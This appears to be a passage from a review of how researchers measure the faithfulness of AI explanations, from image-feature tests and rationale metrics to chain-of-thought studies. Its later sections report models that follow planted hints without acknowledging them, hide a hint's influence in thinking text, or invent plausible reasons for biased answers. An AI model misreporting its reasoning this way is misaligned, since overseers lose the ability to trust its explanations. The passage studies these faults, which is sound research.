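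Colin and colleagues first showed that an older test was flawed. In that test, participants see images that activate a feature strongly and others that activate it weakly, then choose which of two new images activates it strongly. The researchers replaced the strong examples with moderate ones that revealed almost nothing about the feature. Participants should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% on one model and 53.6% on another, apparently by ruling out what the feature was not. An earlier study had rated the first model as more interpretable, at 83% against 80%. The first model's score is 23 points above its new baseline and the second's is about 26 points above, so the order reverses.

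The two new tests offer no answer choices, so participants can't succeed by elimination. They study nine images that strongly activate a feature, heatmaps showing where it responds, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. In one test they click where they expect the feature to respond in a new photograph, and in the other they describe the feature in their own words. The descriptions are scored on plausibility (how well they match the images, according to CLIP) and agreement (how similar they are across participants).

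| Model | Training | Clicking score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Foundation model | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Foundation model | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Foundation model | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
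| SigLIP | Foundation model | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size trained on labelled images. However, ViT-B was the only such model, and the smaller ViT-S beat DINOv3 and CLIP by less than a point on the clicking test, so the evidence that foundation models do worse in general is weaker than the comparison with ViT-B suggests.

Colin and colleagues designed the clicking score so that a click on a spot with average activity scores 50, which they call chance, but random clicks would not average 50. If a feature is concentrated in a small area, the average activity might lie at the 70th percentile of the heatmap. Then 70% of random clicks would fall below it and average 25, while the other 30% would average 75, giving a mean of 40. Random clicks score even lower on more concentrated features, so the scale may understate how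 well people did on them.

The clearest pattern in the results is that models whose features respond to small areas scored better on all three measures, with correlations from 0.82 to 0.99. This makes sense, because a feature that responds to a beak is easier to point to and name than one that responds diffusely across half the photograph.

Colin and colleagues tested too few models to support their further conclusion that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs. With six models, a correlation must exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be statistically significant. The correlations between interpretability and performance on image classification and segmentation (dividing an image into meaningful regions) ranged from −0.48 to −0.77, which would be consistent with a real trade-off. Correlations were near zero only for a third task, grouping the parts of an object.

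Participants' confidence was a poor measure of their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking score, the lowest agreement and the second-lowest plausibility. A ranking based on confidence alone would have placed DINOv2 as the most interpretable of the six.

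## Explanations written as text

*A Survey of the State of Explainable AI for Natural Language Processing* (Danilevsky, Qian and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 50 papers on explaining systems that process language. Of these, 32 (64%) had no standardized evaluation or only an informal one, such as a discussion of how well a few explanations matched human intuition. Twelve papers compared explanations with reference data, and nine used human evaluation.

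Danilevsky and colleagues searched the titles of papers from four language-processing conferences between 2013 and 2019 for words related to explanation. They found 107 papers and dropped 57 that did not focus on how a model reaches its result. If their three categories cover every remaining paper, 18 of the 50 (36%) had a formal evaluation, and three of those 18 used both kinds of formal evaluation. The 95% confidence interval is about 23% to 49%, below the 58% that Nauta and colleagues found for quantitative evaluation over a similar period. Part of the gap may come from how Danilevsky and colleagues sorted the papers. They describe tests that switch off a model's attention weights, but their table has no column for such tests, so it isn't clear how they would have classified a paper that used only one of them.

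Only six of the 50 papers fall into categories that present explanations in natural language. Feature importance, usually shown as highlighted words, accounts for 29, so the 64% figure mostly reflects explanations made of highlights.

Gurrapu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2023) came somewhat closer to written explanations in *Rationalization for Explainable NLP*, which covers 33 papers from 2007 to early 2022 in which a system justifies its output with text. By their classification, 27 of the papers extract that text from the input and only six generate new sentences. They found an evaluation involving people in 15 of the 33 (45%), compared with 18% in the older survey. The difference is poor evidence of growth, because they chose the papers they considered most important for each task and saw no upward trend in human evaluation themselves.

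Gurrapu and colleagues' tables also have a column for the explanation metric, which is blank for 29 papers. The column is an unreliable record of which papers measured their explanations. One of the blanks belongs to Wiegreffe and colleagues, who proposed two measurements of faithfulness, and two of the four filled entries name ways of producing explanations, such as LIME. Gurrapu and colleagues do report that accuracy was the most popular measure and that few papers scored the text of the explanations.

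### Words picked from the input

An extracted rationale is a set of words or sentences that a system picks from its input as the reason for its output. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked such evidence. They also proposed two measurements of faithfulness, both based on the model's output for the class it originally predicted:

comprehensiveness = output for the full text − output without the rationale

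sufficiency = output for the full text − output for the rationale alone

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, because the model's confidence drops when the rationale is removed. It has low sufficiency, because the model's confidence stays high when the rationale is its only input. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means the rationale is more sufficient.

Suppose a classifier names birds from written descriptions. It reads "a large seabird with a hooked beak, resting on open water" and gives "albatross" an output of 0.90. Two explanation methods pick different words:

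| Rationale | Output without it | Output for it alone | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "hooked beak" | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| "open water" | 0.25 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.05 |

A birdwatcher would prefer "hooked beak", but both measurements favour "open water", which is what this classifier relied on.

Some methods score every word instead of picking a few. For these, DeYoung and colleagues took the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the words and averaged the results. They also measured how highly each method ranked the words that people had marked. These are their results for film reviews:

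| Source of the word scores | Agreement with people | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradients | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random scores | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

LIME was the best of the three methods on both measures of faithfulness, but it agreed with people only slightly better than random scores did, so measuring agreement alone would have ranked it last. The random baseline also matters because a method can do worse than random. On e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, attention weights had a sufficiency of 0.583, compared with 0.487 for random scores (lower is better).

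DeYoung and colleagues did not run these tests on systems in which one component picks words and another classifies the text from those words alone. They consider such systems faithful by construction and report only how well their rationales agree with people's. This is partly right, because the classifier can't use words it never receives. But the component that picks the words reads the whole text. It could recognise an albatross from "open water" and pass on only "hooked beak", and the classifier would then answer correctly from a rationale that omits the phrase used to identify the bird.

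One weakness of these measurements is that a model trained on whole sentences may respond oddly to a fragment such as "open water". The deletion test for images has a similar weakness. DeYoung and colleagues present their metrics as a starting point and call the best way to measure faithfulness an open question.

### Similarity to human-written explanations

A generated explanation may contain words that never appeared in the input, so researchers can't always test it by removing its words from the input and checking how the model's output changes. They often compare the explanation with one that a person wrote for the same input, which is also usual for textual rationales in vision. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2021) lists five common scores for this comparison (BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE) and notes that papers on answering questions about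 images generally report all five.

BLEU, for example, counts how many of the words and short word sequences in the generated text also occur in the reference. Suppose an image classifier has labelled a bird an albatross because of the water around it, and the reference explanation is "it has a hooked beak and a white belly". Two systems try to explain the label:

| Generated explanation | True of the classifier? | Matching words | Matching two-word sequences |
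|---|---|---|---|
| "it has a hooked beak and a white head" | No | 8 of 9 | 7 of 8 |
| "it is sitting on open water" | Yes | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 |

The false explanation gets an excellent score and the true one gets a score near zero. Under Nauta and colleagues' rule, a paper that reported these scores would still count as having a quantitative evaluation, even though it measured only plausibility. Danilevsky and colleagues would group it with the 12 papers that compared explanations with reference data.

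The scores are not good evidence of plausibility either. *Local Interpretations for Explainable Natural Language Processing* reports that they often correlate poorly with people's judgements of explanation quality. The reference explanations can also be poor targets. Carton and colleagues, cited in the survey, found that human explanations from several datasets scored badly on comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which suggests that these explanations leave out some of the evidence for the answer.

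Asking people to rate explanations avoids the problem of matching words, but it still measures plausibility, so ratings are more useful alongside a separate test of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses ratings this way, to check that explanations remained plausible after becoming more faithful. Raters generally found the new explanations less redundant and more helpful.

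### Inserting words and rebuilding the input

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, knew of only one earlier paper that had introduced faithfulness tests for generated explanations. In it, Wiegreffe and colleagues checked whether a model's answer and its explanation were similarly robust to noise, and whether both depended on the same input words. Atanasova and colleagues added two tests that produce a percentage.

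Language models were trained to give an answer and an explanation for three tasks. In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). In CoS-E, it answers multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. In ComVE, it picks which of two sentences violates common sense.

The insertion test checks whether an explanation mentions words that changed the answer:

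1. The researchers record the model's answer. In one e-SNLI example, the first sentence describes a man in a black suit playing in a symphony, and the second is "A tall person in a suit." The model answers "neutral".
2. They insert a word or short phrase, trying four candidates at each of four random positions. A second model proposes some of the insertions, and others are random adjectives and adverbs.
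3. They look for insertions that change the answer. Here, changing "a suit" to "a blue suit" makes the model answer "contradiction".
4. They check whether the new explanation contains any of the inserted words. The model wrote, "A man is not a tall person", which leaves out "blue", so the explanation fails.

The ranges below cover four model designs. The designs differ in whether one model produces both the answer and the explanation, and in whether the explanation is written for a given answer. No design was consistently more faithful than the others.

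| Dataset | Inputs where an insertion changed the answer | Inputs with a failed explanation | Failures as a share of changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 61–67% | 31–37% | 49–58% |
| CoS-E | 57–67% | 49–59% | 82–88% |
| ComVE | 58–63% | 43–52% | 74–84% |

Atanasova and colleagues emphasise the middle column, whose denominator includes inputs for which they found no insertion that changed the answer. They warn against reading it as an overall rate of unfaithfulness. An input counts as a failure if the search finds even one insertion that changes the answer but isn't mentioned in the explanation, so trying more candidates could raise the percentage even if the model stayed the same.

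The reconstruction test builds a new input from the reasons in the explanation. If those reasons were enough for the original answer, the model should give the same answer again. In one ComVE example, the model is given "Giraffes have long necks" and "Monkeys have long necks". It correctly picks the sentence about monkeys as the one that violates common sense, and gives the explanation "Monkeys have short necks." The researchers then replace the sentence about giraffes with this explanation. The model now picks "Monkeys have short necks" as the sentence that violates common sense, which contradicts its own explanation.

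On ComVE, 23% to 40% of explanations failed. On e-SNLI, the results table gives 8% to 10%, although the text of the paper gives up to 14%. The e-SNLI rate is low partly because it also counts inputs that Atanasova and colleagues could not rebuild. They could rebuild only 39% to 45% of the inputs, because they relied on common sentence patterns such as "X is the same as Y". Of those, 17% to 24% failed. They found no way to rebuild the CoS-E questions with fixed rules.

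Both tests have limitations, most of which Atanasova and colleagues acknowledge. Adding "blue" might have made the model pay more attention to "tall", in which case an explanation about height could be correct. They presume that such cases are rare but have not investigated them. An explanation can also be true without giving every reason, and some insertions produce odd text, such as "a semi-formal drummer". The insertion test detects only exact words, so it could miss a paraphrase, but a manual check of 800 cases found no paraphrases.

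A system could also easily pass the insertion test without explaining anything, by repeating its whole input in every explanation. It would then mention every inserted word. Failures are therefore more informative than passes, especially in cases like the one about monkeys, where the model rejects its own explanation.

### Why chains of thought have no answer key

A model may reach an answer early and then write a chain of thought to fit it. Because the chain appears before the answer, it can look more like the model's actual reasoning than a justification given afterwards. *FaithCoT-Bench* (2025) calls this post-hoc reasoning and distinguishes it from a spurious reasoning chain, whose steps look coherent but have no real connection to the question or the answer.

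As with other explanations, researchers can't check a chain of thought against the model's actual reasoning, because they have no record of that reasoning. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) therefore treats all current metrics as proxies. It also questions whether people can judge faithfulness, because a reader can't tell from the text how billions of parameters interacted.

Answers are much easier to check than reasoning. Benchmarks for mathematics and science come with correct answers, so authors can report accuracy with no extra work, and many authors originally adopted step-by-step reasoning to raise accuracy. But an accuracy score can miss obvious faults in the explanation. For example, a model might work out 17 × 6 by writing that 10 × 6 = 60 and 7 × 6 = 48, then give the total as 102. This counts as a success because 102 is correct, even though the written steps add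 up to 108 and so can't be how the model got its answer.

### Planted hints

In most of the recent measurements, researchers introduce something that changes the model's answer and check whether the model reports it. For example, a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. A researcher then adds that a professor believes the answer is B, and the model switches to B. Since the hint changed the answer, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

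Chen and colleagues ran this test on two models from early 2025. When a hint had influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions from two benchmarks and six kinds of hint, including an authority's opinion and information the model should not have had. The total of 41,832 runs equals seven per question for each model, one without a hint and six with hints.

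Hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases, or 29% of the runs that contained one. In these cases, the rate at which models acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted this rate better than its size did. The rate also varied by kind of hint, with a low of 35.5%.

The results depend heavily on where researchers look for the acknowledgement. Reasoning models write "thinking" text before the answer that they show to the user. Young compared the two in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), again with 12 open-weight models, using 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a misleading hint:

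| Where words related to the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Thinking text and visible answer | 32.3% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

A researcher would report an acknowledgement rate of 88% from reading the thinking text but 33% from reading only the visible answers.

Measured acknowledgement rates also depend on the rule for recognising an acknowledgement. Young's *Lie to Me* used pattern matching followed by a panel of three language models, and found that hints citing an authority had one of the lowest acknowledgement rates, at 53.9%. In Young's other paper, a keyword analysis, these hints were the most openly acknowledged kind, with the authority mentioned in both the thinking text and the answer in 58.8% of cases. Part of the difference may be that a model can write "the professor says B" and then argue for B on other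 grounds, which mentions the hint without admitting its influence.

Young also reports that three classifiers applied to the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints that cite an authority, some of the classifiers agreed barely more often than they would by chance (κ = 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement). Small differences between models in these tests therefore mean little unless the same classifier was used for all of them.

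### Contradictory answers without hints

Planted hints are artificial, and a model might report its reasoning more faithfully on ordinary questions. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions of the form "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". Some models systematically answered yes to both or no to both, and wrote a plausible argument each time. The paper presents preliminary evidence that these models were biased towards "yes" or "no" and made up reasons to fit.

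The rate of such unfaithful reasoning reached 13% for models in commercial use, but it was far lower for the two models that Chen and colleagues had tested:

| Model | Influential hints that the model did not acknowledge | Unfaithful reasoning on paired questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 75% | 0.04% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 61% | 0.37% |

These results are compatible because the tests have different denominators and measure different faults. The hint test includes only cases in which a hint changed the answer, so in every case there is something the model could leave out. The paired questions can reveal a problem only when the answers contradict each other. A model that answered both questions correctly for a reason missing from its explanation would pass. The 0.04% is therefore a minimum for one kind of unfaithful reasoning, and the 75% applies only to planted hints that changed the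 answer.

### Faithfulness or consistency

All of these tests compare some of a model's outputs with others, so they measure whether its answers and explanations are consistent. None of them examines the computation that produced the answer. An inconsistency is useful evidence because it shows that at least one explanation is incomplete or wrong. Consistent outputs prove much less, since a model could give the same false reason every time.

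Young reports that Parcalabescu and Frank found that several faithfulness measures gave different results on the same data, so at least some of the measures must be capturing something other than faithfulness, or different aspects of it.

The disagreement is clearest for tests that remove part of the reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early version, in which researchers cut off a model's chain of thought after each sentence and ask for the answer. If the model already gives its final answer after one sentence out of five, the other four probably made no difference, which suggests that the reasoning is post-hoc. The paper warns, however, that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful, and that reasoning can affect the answer without being faithful.

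Researchers who use "faithfulness" to mean different things can draw opposite conclusions from the same result. Suppose a model works out 17 × 6 by correctly writing that 10 × 6 = 60, that 7 × 6 = 42, and that the total is 102. A researcher deletes the second step, and the model still answers 102 because it can redo the calculation. This chain of thought is unfaithful if faithfulness means that the answer depended on the written steps, but it may be faithful if the word means that the steps accurately describe how the model calculates.

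*Explainability in Practice* (Mohammadi, Bagheri and colleagues, 2025) cites a well-known finding from 2023 experiments that larger models reasoned less faithfully than smaller ones. The experiments cut off the models' reasoning, added mistakes to it and paraphrased it. The larger models may have appeared less faithful simply because they were better at finding the answer without the missing steps.

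*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) supports this interpretation. It compared a metric of this type with human judgements of whether each chain of thought was faithful. The metric gave faithful chains higher scores only 35% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When the answer was correct, chains that people considered faithful averaged 0.23, while those they considered post-hoc averaged 0.41. The paper's explanation is that a model that has really solved a problem can recover the answer when steps are missing, while a model that wrote its steps to support a particular answer can't.

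The annotators may have labelled well-argued reasoning as faithful, in which case their labels measure plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argued that people should not rate faithfulness, and *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* makes a similar argument about chains of thought. But the labels are unlikely to be the whole problem. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* cites work by Gur-Arieh and colleagues, who found below-chance results for related metrics on cases constructed so that the right verdict was known.

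*Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) raises a similar doubt. It examined the common assumption that reasoning is post-hoc if the model gives the same answer without it. In its experiments, answers stayed the same mostly when the model had a strong initial belief, but unfaithful reasoning was more common when the belief was weak. A paper that measured unfaithfulness by unchanged answers could therefore label the wrong cases unfaithful. Such a paper would still count as claiming a faithfulness test, as 56% of the papers in the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues did.

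Lyu and colleagues avoid part of the dispute by making the written reasoning produce the answer. Their language model translates a question into code, which an ordinary program then runs. Mohammadi and colleagues describe the result as faithful by construction. This is true of the step from code to answer, but the code doesn't show why the model chose that translation. The approach also works only for questions that someone could express as code, which excludes most open-ended reasoning.
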